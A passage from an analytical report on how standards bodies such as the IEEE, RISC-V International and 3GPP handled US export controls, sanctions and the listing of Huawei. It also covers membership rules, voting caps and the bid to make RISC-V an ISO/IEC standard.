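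This did not cover closed technical conversations. The version that the IEEE Standards Association issued on 23 May let a listed company join leadership and governance meetings as long as the discussion was limited to business, logistics and governance. The company could not attend when the leadership discussed technical matters in private. The association did not rule on private talks between individual participants and told them to ask their own lawyers.

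The wider organisation was much stricter about its journals. On 22 May, IEEE (2019) told its volunteers that a listed organisation or its employees could not see a submitted manuscript until the IEEE had accepted it for publication. They could act as editors or reviewers only after that, which effectively excluded them from peer review. They could still submit their own papers, but until acceptance the IEEE's staff and volunteers could help only with things like grammar and layout.

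Peer review was the activity that was not public, because editors send manuscripts to a few reviewers in confidence and a rejected manuscript might never be published. The IEEE treated sending a manuscript to a Huawei reviewer as giving Huawei unpublished technology. That was a cautious reading, because the EAR's publication exemption also covers manuscripts that authors send to journal editors and reviewers in the hope of publication.

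The IEEE's ban on Huawei reviewers drew a quick reaction. According to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* (2019), a screenshot of an email telling editors-in-chief to exclude Huawei colleagues spread widely on Chinese social media. siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers* reported that the China Computer Federation, a professional society, said it would suspend cooperation with the IEEE's publications division. The IEEE meanwhile asked the US government how far the controls applied.

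The IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, eleven days after imposing it. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) credited the talks with the government and acknowledged that many members had been unhappy about treating reviewers according to their employer. South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* (2019) reported that the government had clarified that export controls did not apply to the IEEE's publishing. The Chinese protest may have made the IEEE act faster, but reversing the decision would have been much riskier without the clarification.

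The new guidance from the IEEE (2019) also distinguished listed companies from their employees. The May text barred listed persons from ordering an IEEE hat or coffee mug for shipment from the United States, but the June text let Huawei employees have one sent to their homes. The June text also dropped the ban on nonpublic technical discussions in conference planning and leadership groups outside standards work. Huawei employees could still join a technical mailing list only if it was open or had a public archive.

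The IEEE kept its standards work open to listed participants, and the standards themselves remained shared. Listed participants had less than an equal say in closed technical meetings and, for eleven days, in the journals. The IEEE's independence suffered most, because the question of who could review a paper went to the US government. The government had not ordered the IEEE to exclude reviewers, but the IEEE's lawyers had to guess what the rules meant, and the penalties for guessing wrong included prison.

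### The consortia that cut Huawei back

AppleInsider reported that Huawei's standing had changed in three industry consortia by 24 May that year. The SD Association, which sets the standards for SD memory cards, had removed Huawei, and the Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies Wi-Fi products, had restricted it. Huawei had voluntarily left JEDEC, which writes standards for memory chips and other semiconductors.

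In a statement that Android Authority published, the Wi-Fi Alliance said it had "temporarily restricted" Huawei's participation in activities covered by the Commerce Department's order but had not revoked the company's membership.

The SD Association reportedly gave two explanations for Huawei's disappearance from its list of members. AppleInsider, citing the newspaper Nikkei, reported that the association had attributed the removal to the Trump administration's orders. Huawei was back on the list by 29 May. *Huawei Is Back In The SD Association And Other Important Associations* (Chaparadza, 2019) reports that a spokesperson then said the association had only modified the membership to comply with the order, never cancelled it, and that a technical issue had removed the name from the website. Both accounts could be partly true, but it is a strange coincidence that the technical issue occurred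 in the same week as the US listing.

According to Chaparadza, all three consortia had reinstated Huawei by the end of May. It is less clear what Huawei regained, because the SD Association's spokesperson did not explain how the association had modified the membership. The temporary licence did not cover memory cards, so the consortia more likely reinstated Huawei because they had realised that membership itself was lawful, since listing a company on a website gives it no technology.

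*Export Restrictions, Membership Organizations and Huawei* outlines what lawful membership looked like. A consortium could accept Huawei as a member, tell it about prices and published products, and certify its devices. It could also listen to anything Huawei said about technical requirements, as long as nobody discussed it. It could not let Huawei into members-only technical discussions, show it drafts or minutes, or give it test tools, even if the consortium planned to publish the result later. Such membership is of little use to a company that wants its own designs in the standard.

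Without membership, Huawei could still build products to the finished specifications but had no say in developing them, as ChannelNews' *Huawei Forced To Modify Membership* pointed out. The consortia therefore kept one shared standard and the part of open access that covers using it. Huawei lost its equal say at least for a while, and probably for longer than the website suggested. The consortia decided no more independently than the IEEE, because they faced the same uncertainty about US law.

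### Screening at the door

The CHERI Alliance, a newer organisation, promotes CHERI, a processor technology that makes hardware enforce limits on which parts of memory a program may use. Its *Export Controls and CHERI Technology* says that, before joining, applicants must confirm that they are not subject to sanctions, restricted-party lists, export-control prohibitions or other legal restrictions that would prevent them from taking part.

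The alliance encourages members to publish specifications and software under open licences, and it regards the core CHERI designs as open technology that anyone may build on. But its members also work with private code, unreleased designs and confidential engineering discussions, and the alliance warns them that intending to publish later is typically not enough to escape export controls. Under the US rules since 2024, that intention can be enough for standards work on low-level technology. The warning still makes sense as general advice, because members come from several jurisdictions and do a lot besides writing standards.

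The number of companies the confirmation excludes depends on how strictly the alliance reads it. The clause covers restrictions that "would prevent participation", and a company on the Entity List might reasonably argue that US law no longer prevents it from doing standards work. A cautious company would probably not apply. The alliance also does not say which countries' lists count, which could cause difficulty because governments list each other's companies. An American firm on China's export control list would have to decide whether the clause covers that listing.

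This approach is simple and avoids a scramble like the one in May 2019, because listed companies never join. But it gives up part of open access and equal say from the start. A listed company may still download the public specifications, much as Huawei could still make memory cards. The approach also weakens independent decision, because the alliance uses governments' lists to decide admissions it could otherwise have judged case by case.

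### Does openness protect a body?

The IEEE gives the best evidence that openness affected how listed participants were treated. In the same week and under the same law, the New York corporation continued to include them in its open standards meetings but not in its confidential peer review. The temporary licence that named the IEEE cannot explain the difference, because the standards arm took its position a day before BIS issued it.

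The other bodies provide weaker evidence about whether openness affected how listed companies were treated. The IETF is open, but its participants are also individuals, which makes a listed company harder to exclude anyway. The consortia are closed, but they are also made up of companies and had strong commercial reasons to avoid a dispute with the Commerce Department. With so few cases, these explanations are hard to separate.

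Peer review also went back to normal without becoming more open. Reviewers still saw manuscripts in confidence on 3 June, and only the IEEE's understanding of the law had changed. A body that worked in private depended on how BIS interpreted the rules, and a favourable interpretation was enough to let that work resume. BIS's exemption for standards work had the same effect on a larger scale. Openness mattered most from 2019 to 2022, while the exemption was missing or narrow, and it still matters for work outside the exemption.

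The CHERI Alliance complicates the claim in another way, because it publishes a great deal but still screens its members. Openness protects an exchange with a listed company only if anyone could have listened in at the time.

The claim mostly fails for sanctions. The IETF is about as open as a standards body can be, and it still checks its registrants against OFAC's lists and keeps the power to turn them away. Openness helps against sanctions only to the extent that people can take part without a transaction. An engineer whose registration the IETF revoked could still post to the mailing list, where the IETF makes its decisions. In a body that decides in paid meetings, or admits only members who sign a contract and pay dues, she would have no other way to take part.

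## RISC-V International and the move to Switzerland

The IETF stayed under US law and relied on its openness. RISC-V International, a standards body for computer chips, publishes its specifications just as freely, but its board decided that openness was not enough. In March 2020 the organization moved its legal seat from Delaware to Switzerland, although no government had yet restricted its work. Since 2023, members of Congress have been asking the Commerce Department to restrict Americans' participation in the organization.

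### What an instruction set is

An instruction set, or instruction set architecture (ISA), is the list of basic operations that a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory, together with the code that triggers each one. RISC-V International's *FAQ* compares it to a vocabulary that software uses to talk to hardware. A program called a compiler translates what a programmer writes in a language such as C into a long series of these instructions, which the processor then runs.

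A program compiled for one instruction set will not run directly on a processor built for another. A new instruction set is therefore not much use until it has operating systems, compilers and applications, which take years to produce. This is one reason two instruction sets cover most of the market. According to *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), x86, from the US companies Intel and AMD, runs most laptops and desktops, and Arm, from a British company mostly owned by Japan's SoftBank, runs nearly all phones. Both are proprietary, and even large chip designers depend on a licence. AMD licenses x86 from Intel and Apple licenses Arm, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

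If a government stopped Arm from licensing to a Chinese company that designs phone chips on its instruction set, the company could not easily switch to another one, because the apps on its customers' phones would not run on it. RISC-V has no licensor that a government could pressure. Anyone may download the specification, design a processor to fit it and sell the result without paying or asking permission. The company would still have to move its software to RISC-V, which is expensive, but nobody could then cut off its access to the instruction set.

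The specification is only a starting point for making a chip, however. RISC-V International compares it to a dictionary, which can't run programs. A company has to design circuits that carry out the instructions, or license someone else's design, and then find software to lay out the circuits and a factory to make them. Processors that run the same instructions can differ enormously in speed and power use, and chip companies compete on those differences.

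Krste Asanović and two graduate students started RISC-V at the University of California, Berkeley, in May 2010. According to RISC-V International, Intel and Microsoft were the main funders of their laboratory. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, did not fund the original instruction set but played a significant part in its later development. Nobody filed patents on RISC-V, and the instruction set effectively entered the public domain when Berkeley published technical reports on it, starting in 2011. Its core had been public for twelve years when the first proposals to control it emerged in Washington.

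### Why the foundation left Delaware

The RISC-V Foundation began in 2015 with 36 founding members. According to RISC-V International, it first publicly mentioned moving at its December 2018 summit, after companies had asked for assurance that they would keep access to a technology in which they were making decades-long investments.

*US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*, a Reuters story published by the South China Morning Post in late 2019, is the fullest account from the time. Calista Redmond, then the foundation's chief executive, told Reuters that nobody had restricted its work, but that members around the world would be "a lot more comfortable" if it were incorporated outside the United States. She would not name the members who had asked for the move. The board approved it unanimously. Ted Speers of the US chip maker Microchip has sat on the board since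 it began, so at least one American company must have voted in favour.

Accounts of the motive differ. RISC-V International maintains that it did not choose Switzerland because of "any one country, company, government, or event", and that the move does not get around any existing restriction. CSIS, which is sympathetic to the body, states as fact that it moved to avoid possible breaches of US restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese members. The dates are consistent with both accounts. The plan was public five months before BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, so the listing cannot have prompted the plan. But the listing came before Reuters reported the board's decision, and by then members had watched the IEEE and several consortia work out at short notice what they could still say to Huawei.

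RISC-V International grew from 236 members in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025, according to CSIS. When it moved to Switzerland, it also changed its membership classes, and individuals, universities and non-profits can now join for free. Many of the new members probably joined because membership is free and RISC-V had become popular, rather than because of the move.

### What the move changed

CSET argues that because RISC-V International operates outside the United States, BIS cannot restrict the publication of its standards or keep Chinese companies out of the work, and that BIS's only clear option is to restrict the American participants. This is mostly right about the body's own decisions. A Delaware corporation has to obey every US rule that applies to US companies, and when a rule is unclear its lawyers have to guess what it requires, as the IEEE's did. A Swiss association can choose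 its members without first considering how the US government would react.

However, most of the US rules that complicate standards work do not depend on where the standards body is incorporated. The EAR apply to American technology anywhere in the world, and OFAC's sanctions bind Americans even when they live abroad.

| Situation | Seat in Delaware | Seat in Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| OFAC puts a member on the SDN List | The body must freeze the member's dues and stop serving it | US law does not bind the body directly, but its American members and suppliers must keep away from the blocked member |
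| An American engineer tells a Chinese engineer in Zurich about controlled, unpublished technology | Export, may need a licence | Export, may need a licence |
| They have the same conversation in California | Deemed export, may need a licence | Deemed export, may need a licence |
| A Chinese member buys American chip-design software | US export rules apply | US export rules apply |
| A Chinese member orders advanced chips from a foreign factory that uses American equipment | US export rules can apply | US export rules can apply |

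The last two rows matter most to a Chinese company that wants to build fast processors. In May 2025 BIS told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, then dropped the requirement that July as part of a trade deal. Using RISC-V could not have protected anyone from that requirement. BIS's rule of November 2026, which also restricts remote access to AI chips, tightens the controls on chip manufacturing. Under an earlier rule, factories have to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule leaves factories and chip-packaging companies fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the rules do not class the chip's designer as "approved" or "authorized". A Chinese designer faces this obstacle whether it uses a free instruction set or an Arm licence.

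RISC-V International also relies on American suppliers. The Linux Foundation, a US nonprofit, provides operational support, which may include member management, accounting, legal services and computer systems. Engineers write the specification on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The US government could hinder the body's work by restricting these suppliers, without issuing any order to a Swiss association. RISC-V International can therefore make decisions more independently than it could in Delaware, but that independence still depends partly on the US government choosing not to restrict its suppliers.

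### Switzerland has sanctions too

Swiss neutrality concerns wars between states and does not stop the Swiss government from imposing sanctions. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the government adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia. Anyone in Switzerland who holds money for a person or company on the sanctions list has to freeze it. If a listed company wanted to join RISC-V International, the body could not treat its fee like any other member's.

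Swiss law allows the government to adopt sanctions from the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or Switzerland's most important trading partners. The government decides case by case, and in 2022 it declined to adopt the EU's ban on the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik. The United States is also one of Switzerland's largest trading partners, so the law might allow the government to adopt American sanctions against a Chinese company. That looks unlikely, but a body with Chinese members depends on Swiss policy not changing.

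Switzerland was still a sensible choice for RISC-V's members in 2020. They feared a sudden American measure against Chinese companies, and Switzerland had much less reason than the United States to restrict those companies. The same move would have done far less for a body worried mainly about Russian members.

### What a seat costs

RISC-V International's *Amended and Restated Internal Regulations* (2026), which the board last amended on 15 May 2026, set out the Swiss body's rules. A member's class depends on what it pays.

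| Class | Yearly fee | Say on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Premier, with a board seat | At least $250,000 | Appoints one director |
| Premier, without a board seat | $100,000 | Votes with the strategic members for three directors |
| Strategic | $5,000 to $35,000, depending on number of employees | Votes with the premier members that have no seat for three directors |
| Community: individuals, universities, non-profits | None | Elects two directors, one of them an academic |

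Any kind of legal entity can buy a premier seat, including a government department. Brazil's science ministry has one.

RISC-V International's regulations set no national quotas, and being on a US list does not change which membership a company can buy. Huawei and Phytium, a Chinese processor maker, are both on the Entity List, and each has a director on the same terms as Google and Nvidia. Under the rules, then, listed companies still have a fully equal say. Some other consortia cut back Huawei's membership in 2019, but at RISC-V International it has a director and can also appoint a representative to the Technical Steering Committee, which must approve every specification before the board can ratify it.

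Money buys influence under these rules, and the regulations set no limit on the number of premier seats. RISC-V International currently lists 22 directors, 17 from premier members. Six of the 22 work for Chinese organisations. If eleven more Chinese members each bought a seat and nobody else responded, Chinese organisations would hold 17 of 33 seats, a majority, for an extra $2.75 million a year. A government could easily fund that, but its rivals could buy seats just as easily, and the board can raise the fee.

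Changing the regulations is harder, because an amendment needs the votes of at least 80% of the directors in office. With 22 directors that means 18 votes, so any five directors can block a change. The six from Chinese organisations could block one together, and so could the directors from American companies, but neither group could pass one alone. This rule is probably the best protection for equal say in the regulations, and it would be easy to copy.

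The regulations also protect other members if a government forces one of them to leave. A company that contributes to a specification grants a royalty-free licence to any patents that the contribution requires, and the licence continues after the company's membership ends. So a US company that had to withdraw could not enforce those patents against Chinese members.

Contributions are not confidential unless the board decides otherwise for a particular working group. This puts RISC-V International in much the same position as the IETF under the EAR's publication exemption. People can also comment on the specification through GitHub without joining. The board is less open, since the rules require stand-in directors, at least, to keep its materials confidential.

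### Counting the Chinese seats

Published counts of Chinese influence in RISC-V International vary widely, partly because people have counted different things. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to BIS on 30 September 2025 that Chinese firms made up "nearly half" of the board (Warner 2025). The current list of directors does not support this. The six Chinese directors, from Huawei, Phytium, ESWIN, Stream Computing, the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip and the RIOS Laboratory, make up 27% of the board. Eight directors work for US companies: Qualcomm, GlobalFoundries, Nvidia, SiFive, Google, Microsoft, Microchip and IBM's Red Hat. A ninth comes from Tenstorrent, which started in Canada and has large American operations. Europe has five directors, and Taiwan and Brazil have one each.

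The board may have looked different when Warner wrote, or he may have meant the premier members, among whom China's share is much closer to his figure. CSIS counted 24 premier members in 2025, of which 12 were in China, nine in the United States and one each in Taiwan, Brazil and Spain. It described the board as split among the United States, China and Europe, with the United States slightly ahead. Some premier members pay the lower fee and have no director, which would explain how China could have half the premier members but much less than half the board seats.

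The number of premier members matters more for the technical work, because every premier member can appoint someone to the Technical Steering Committee, whether or not it pays for a director. If CSIS's count still holds, Chinese organisations can fill about half of the seats that premier members appoint, although other people sit on the committee too. The officers' posts currently have no Chinese holders. The chair works for Qualcomm, and the vice chair, secretary and treasurer come from GlobalFoundries, Tenstorrent and the Austrian company VRULL.

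Some directors also have roles in China's own RISC-V organisations. According to RISC-V International, Ning He of ESWIN holds the rotating chair of a RISC-V committee run by the China Electronics Standardization Association, and Yungang Bao of the Beijing institute founded the China RISC-V Alliance. An American critic could take these dual roles as evidence that Beijing is steering the international body, but they also give the people who would lead any Chinese breakaway a stake in keeping the common standard.

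### The case for licences

Calls for controls began in October 2023, when Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Reuters in a statement published by Dawn that the Chinese Communist Party was "abusing RISC-V" to get around American dominance in chip-design intellectual property. A month later, 18 lawmakers from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, they included its chairman, Mike Gallagher, its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, and Senator Marco Rubio.

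In the argument published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023), the lawmakers noted that Western firms own the main chip designs and instruction sets, so governments can require licences before Chinese companies get them. They argued that RISC-V removes this control, and believed that China was adopting it for that reason. They quoted Ni Guangnan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who linked RISC-V to technological self-reliance, and cited a report that China accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. They also said that American engineers reportedly did much of the work on the standard, so American expertise was helping China escape American controls.

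The lawmakers proposed that Commerce use its powers under the Export Control Reform Act to require US persons to get a licence before working with China on RISC-V or any other instruction set. A rule aimed at US persons would apply despite RISC-V International's move to Switzerland, which the lawmakers suspected was an "anticipatory move to avoid U.S. restrictions".

Warner asked for something narrower two years later. He accepted that open-source work benefits the United States and that RISC-V "holds great promise" for American chip designers, but he objected to companies on the Entity List helping to run the organisation. He urged BIS to consider its deemed-export authority where US firms contribute to projects that give governance roles to companies on the Entity List or on BIS's list of people denied export privileges. He also wanted BIS to identify open-source and open-standards organisations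 in important technologies and write guidance for US companies on joining them. In his letter, he named the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees widely used AI software, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which works on links between supercomputers, as bodies that have admitted leading Chinese firms.

Under Warner's proposal, controls would apply to everybody else's contributions to a standards body if a listed company sat on its board. This would give standards bodies a strong reason to remove listed companies from their boards, which would directly undermine equal say among members. Even a body based abroad would come under this pressure, because its American members would face a licence requirement and would press for the removal.

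The proposal also conflicts with BIS's existing exemptions for public material and standards work. To do what Warner suggests, BIS would have to narrow the standards exemption for bodies led by listed companies, and so return to judging the organisation, as it did from 2020 to 2022.

### The replies

Redmond answered the first calls for controls in a blog post that TechCentral reported in October 2023. She compared RISC-V to Ethernet and wrote that a company could learn no more about making a chip from RISC-V's published standards than from proprietary suppliers such as Arm. She warned that splitting the standard would produce "a world of incompatible solutions" that duplicate effort and close off markets.

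CSIS makes a similar case. The standard contains no sensitive intellectual property, and companies can work on it without revealing any, because they put their secrets into their own processors. If the US government forced American firms out, Chinese and other firms would continue the work, and the American firms would have to follow a standard they no longer influenced, pay for a proprietary one or use something less efficient. Some might have to support several incompatible versions of RISC-V.

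CSET adds that start-ups might leave the United States, or incorporate elsewhere in the first place, to keep taking part. It compares the proposal to the Huawei listing, which drove US firms out of telecoms standards work until BIS wrote its exemption.

These replies are convincing on the risk of leaking secrets. When contributions are non-confidential by default, little secret information can leak through official channels, although engineers who meet regularly will explain more to each other than they write down. A licence requirement would stop those conversations, but Chinese companies could still read the published specification.

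But the lawmakers worried less about leaked secrets than about the standard letting China do without Western licences, and their critics largely agree that it does. CSET expects ordinary processors to become fast enough one day to fall under US chip controls, since BIS does not intend to loosen its thresholds, and says RISC-V could then help China design processors that it cannot buy. It judged in 2024 that there was no threat yet, partly because AI chips typically used their makers' own instruction sets. That reason is weaker now, because CSIS reports that Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI, expected by late 2024 to ship about a billion RISC-V cores across its products, where they mostly do control tasks. One of the Chinese directors, David Chen of Stream Computing, is responsible for promoting RISC-V for AI.

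The disagreement is therefore about whether an American withdrawal would slow China much. CSET doubts it, given RISC-V's importance to China, but calls the effect unclear, and the lawmakers offered no estimate. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the recent work on the specification came from American engineers. Without such evidence, the critics have the better argument about the remedy, because a licence rule would burden US companies and might do little to Chinese ones. The lawmakers may still be right that an open instruction set weakens export controls in the long run, but preventing that would have required action before Berkeley published the manual.

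### What the Commerce Department has done

According to the South China Morning Post's *US is reviewing risks of China’s use of open-source RISC-V chip technology*, the Commerce Department told the lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the potential risks of China's use of RISC-V and whether its powers could address them. The department also said it would be careful not to harm American companies in the international groups that work on RISC-V.

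Three months later, BIS issued a rule that low-level technology that participants release for standards work is not subject to the EAR, whoever receives it. The rule was not about RISC-V, but it reduced the legal risk for American engineers in RISC-V's working groups while Congress wanted those groups restricted.

Commerce does not appear to have published the outcome of its review. BIS does not appear to have issued a rule that singles out RISC-V, or to have acted on Warner's request in the fourteen months since he made it. Its large rule of November 2026 concentrates on who can use advanced chips and who can have them made. BIS may have judged that factories and finished chips are easier to control than a public document. The review may also still be open, or nobody may want to reopen the subject during a trade truce with China. BIS could still change course quickly, as it did over the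 5G clause in 2019.

The large American members have stayed despite the threat of export controls. Qualcomm, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all have directors on the board, as do two companies on the Entity List.

### The bid for ISO/IEC recognition

The rival blocs still use one RISC-V specification. Shen (2026), in *World working together 'as one ecosystem' on RISC-V chip research*, quotes Qi Xiaoning, a vice-president at Alibaba, who told a conference in July that companies from the United States, China, India, Brazil and Europe were working on RISC-V together. Alibaba designs RISC-V processors, so he has reason to sound optimistic, but the make-up of RISC-V International's board supports his claim.

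The shared standard could still split without any government ordering it. RISC-V is modular, so designers can add their own instructions to the common base, and software that relies on one company's additions will not run on another company's chip. RISC-V International's main defence is its trademark. According to the organisation's FAQ, a company whose changes go beyond the framework may not call the result RISC-V, but this works only on companies that want the name. In October 2024 the body also ratified RVA23, a standard set of extensions that chip makers and programmers can agree to support.

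In October 2025 JTC 1, the joint technical committee of ISO and the IEC, approved RISC-V International as a submitter of publicly available specifications. This status, which the W3C already has, lets an outside body put forward a finished specification as a draft international standard instead of having an ISO committee write one from scratch. In *RISC-V Takes First Step Toward International Standardization*, Andrea Gallo (2025), RISC-V International's chief executive, says he wants "impartial recognition" from a trusted organisation and a clear line between the approved instruction set and incompatible variants. Gallo also cites JTC 1's chair, Phil Wennblom, who expects easier access to markets because many countries base their national standards on international ones. According to Gallo, no instruction set has become an international standard before.

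The bid has moved fairly quickly since then. The draft of the manual's first volume, which covers the instructions that ordinary programs use, was registered on 29 May 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 26791-1* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute. Finland's standards body then asked for comments from 2 August to 2 October, according to SFS's *ISO/IEC DIS 26791-1* (2026), and Germany's asked for them by 23 October, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 26791-1* (2026). DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 26791-2* (2026) gives the same deadline for the second volume, which covers the privileged instructions that operating systems need. DIN sells the first draft for €154.60, although RISC-V International gives its manual away.

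ISO and the IEC do not appear to have announced a result yet. Under their general rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The United States and China have one vote each, whatever their companies have paid for seats on RISC-V's own board.

Approval would give governments a stake in the common text that they do not have now. A country that adopted the ISO version as its national standard would find it more awkward to promote an incompatible one, and a US rule against working on an international standard would be harder to defend than a rule against working with one association in Switzerland. Approval would not protect anyone from licence requirements on people or technology, and it would not spread the legal risk much, since ISO and the IEC are both based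 in Geneva, under the same Swiss sanctions law.

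## How 3GPP shares out votes and leadership between rival blocs

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the standards for mobile networks, has no legal seat that it could move to get further from US law, as RISC-V International did. 3GPP's specifications let a phone from one maker work on another maker's network almost anywhere in the world. Huawei was already one of 3GPP's biggest participants when BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, and it has remained one.

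### A partnership nobody incorporated

3GPP began in December 1998 to develop the third generation of mobile networks, according to the survey *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024). Its seven partners are regional standards organisations: ETSI in Europe, ATIS in the United States, the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), TTA in South Korea, TSDSI in India, and ARIB and TTC in Japan. ATIS says 3GPP has specified every mobile generation since 3G.

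3GPP is a collaborative activity between these organisations and "not a legal entity", according to the working procedures it has followed since January (3GPP, 2026). A company joins one of the partners and registers for 3GPP through it, becoming an "individual member" whose engineers attend as its representatives. It stays a member until it dissolves, resigns from its partner or is expelled by that partner.

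This limited what a US listing could do. The US government could not order 3GPP to drop Huawei, because there was no organisation to receive the order. It could have pressed ATIS, but ATIS can expel only its own members. Chinese companies join through CCSA or ETSI, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. CCSA operates under Chinese law and ETSI under French law. 3GPP's support staff also work at ETSI, in the south of France.

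Like the members, the specifications are only loosely tied to any one country. According to 3GPP, they have no legal standing until a partner adopts them as its own standards. A Chinese regulator can therefore refer to a CCSA document, and an American regulator to an ATIS document with the same technical content. The partners have promised to use their best endeavours to adopt the common text, and the procedures discourage changes to its technical parts.

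If a country's regulations require a particular feature, 3GPP includes it in the specification as an option, and the technical groups should not debate whether it belongs there. The 5G specifications similarly include AES, which the US government adopted as its standard, alongside an encryption algorithm from Sweden and one from China. Offering options avoids many of the fights that a single compulsory text would cause, though each option adds work for manufacturers.

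The listing did affect American delegates. 3GPP publishes its specifications free of charge, but only members' delegates and a few invited observers and guests can attend its working groups. For ten months from August 2019, BIS's rules made it legally risky for American engineers to explain unpublished technology there. For a short time in 2019, 3GPP also required chairs to read out a statement on compliance with the US export rules, according to *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023), but Huawei's delegates stayed in the meetings.

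### From a contribution to a decision

A company that wants something in the standard submits a contribution, a document proposing text or a technical solution. To start a new project, it needs at least four supporting members and the approval of one of three technical specification groups. One group covers the radio link, another covers the core network and phones, and the third covers the overall system. Most detailed arguments happen in the working groups below them.

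The groups try to reach consensus, which 3GPP defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. If they can't, the chair can call a vote. Each member has one vote, and a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

When only a small minority objects, the chair can declare a "working agreement" instead. The group then proceeds with the majority's approach, and opponents have until a week before the next suitable meeting to demand a vote. If fewer than 71% support the agreement, the group must undo every change that relied on it. A few companies therefore can't stop the work unless they find enough allies to defeat the agreement in a vote.

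If 150 members vote, a proposal needs 107 votes in favour, so 44 opponents can defeat it. Companies from one bloc would struggle to collect 107 votes, but they might well find 44. Both sides therefore have good reason to bargain before anyone calls a vote. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists about 140 ballots for chairs and vice chairs between March 2021 and May 2025, but only 17 on technical questions or working agreements. None of the 17 is marked as coming from the radio groups.

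Members can appeal to the Project Co-ordination Group, where the seven partners oversee the work and write the procedures. The partners aim for consensus there too, but if they vote, each has one vote and a proposal again needs 71%, or five of the seven votes. The American, European and South Korean partners and the two Japanese ones could therefore change the rules over the objections of China and India. CCSA, the Chinese partner, needs two allies to block a change. But outvoting it on something important would be risky, because China could leave with few legal consequences and the partners confirm 3GPP's continuation for only a year at a time.

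### How a company multiplies its votes

Each member has one vote, but a large company can register several subsidiaries as members, through the same partner or different ones. On a voting list that 3GPP (2021) published, AT&T appears once through ATIS and again, as a Belgian subsidiary, through ETSI, with separate voting rights for each. Western and Chinese companies can both do this, so voting power is much less equal than the phrase "one member, one vote" implies.

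In February 2024, 3GPP started to cap these votes. Each member now declares its corporate group. In any ballot, at most 16 members of a group can vote, and at most eight of them can have joined through the same partner. In the 150-vote example, one group could supply at most 16 of the 44 votes needed to block a proposal, so three groups using their full allowance could still block it together. Before the cap, a single company with enough subsidiaries could in principle have blocked it alone.

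The cap doesn't deal with companies that coordinate without sharing a parent. 3GPP treats companies as one group if a parent consolidates them in its financial statements. China's three big mobile operators are all state-owned, but each publishes its own accounts, so they would probably count as three groups. The cap limits Huawei's and Ericsson's votes in the same way, but it would not stop a government from asking several companies to vote together.

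Voting rights also depend on attendance. A company normally gains a vote in a group at the second in-person meeting it attends, and loses it after missing three in a row. People who follow an in-person meeting remotely cannot vote or formally object. A refused visa can therefore hurt a 3GPP member more than an IETF participant, whose group makes decisions on a mailing list. Large companies can send someone else or give a proxy to another member. A small company with one specialist can still use a proxy if it already has a vote.

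### Who gets to chair

Chairs matter more than the small number of technical votes suggests, because they judge whether a group has reached consensus. They also decide when to vote, how to word the question and, if there are two options, which one the group votes on first.

The members of each group elect their chair and vice chairs for two years, by secret ballot if more than one person stands. A candidate needs 71% of the vote to win in the first round. If nobody reaches that, the post eventually goes to whichever of the last two candidates gets more votes, so a bloc cannot keep a post empty the way it can block a proposal. Chairs normally serve at most two terms in a row if someone else wants the job. Candidates need a letter of support from their employer but must act impartially once elected.

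Since February 2025, 3GPP has tied the balance of leadership posts more closely to where companies have their headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot nominate a candidate as European through its German subsidiary. Each working group has one chair and up to two vice chairs, and companies linked to the same regional partner can hold at most two of these three posts. If they hold two for four years, they can hold only one for the next four. Neither limit applies if nobody else stands.

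The chair and vice chairs should also come from different ITU regions. There are only three, and China, Japan, South Korea and India are all in the same one. A Chinese chair can therefore make it harder for a Korean company's candidate to become vice chair, even though Samsung and Huawei are not usually seen as one bloc. The rules apply equally to every company but slightly favour European and American candidates.

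Companies complained that chairs favoured their employers long before Huawei became a concern. In 2011 TruePosition, an American maker of location technology, sued Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent in a US court, along with ETSI and 3GPP. In 2014, probably in response to the case, 3GPP added competition-law requirements to its procedures, including training for chairs and a duty on members to exhaust internal appeals before suing. 3GPP's lack of legal personality didn't prevent the lawsuit, and it is a better defence against an order to expel a member than against a lawsuit over how members behave.

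### Lenovo and the 5G codes

These rules protect a company from being outvoted by one rival with many subsidiaries, but they do much less to protect it from pressure from within its own country, as Lenovo found after 3GPP chose the channel codes for 5G.

In autumn 2016, 3GPP's main radio working group had to choose channel codes for 5G, which add extra bits to a transmission so that the receiver can find and repair errors. Qualcomm and many other companies supported low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, while Huawei supported polar codes. The group eventually chose LDPC codes for users' data and polar codes for the short control messages between phones and base stations. One would expect this kind of compromise when either side can block the other.

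Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, supported LDPC codes for part of the decision. According to Bate, a speaker at a Defense One event, Lenovo's representative voted for Qualcomm's proposal, faced an "epic backlash in China for being unpatriotic" and later switched to Huawei's (Defense One, 2021).

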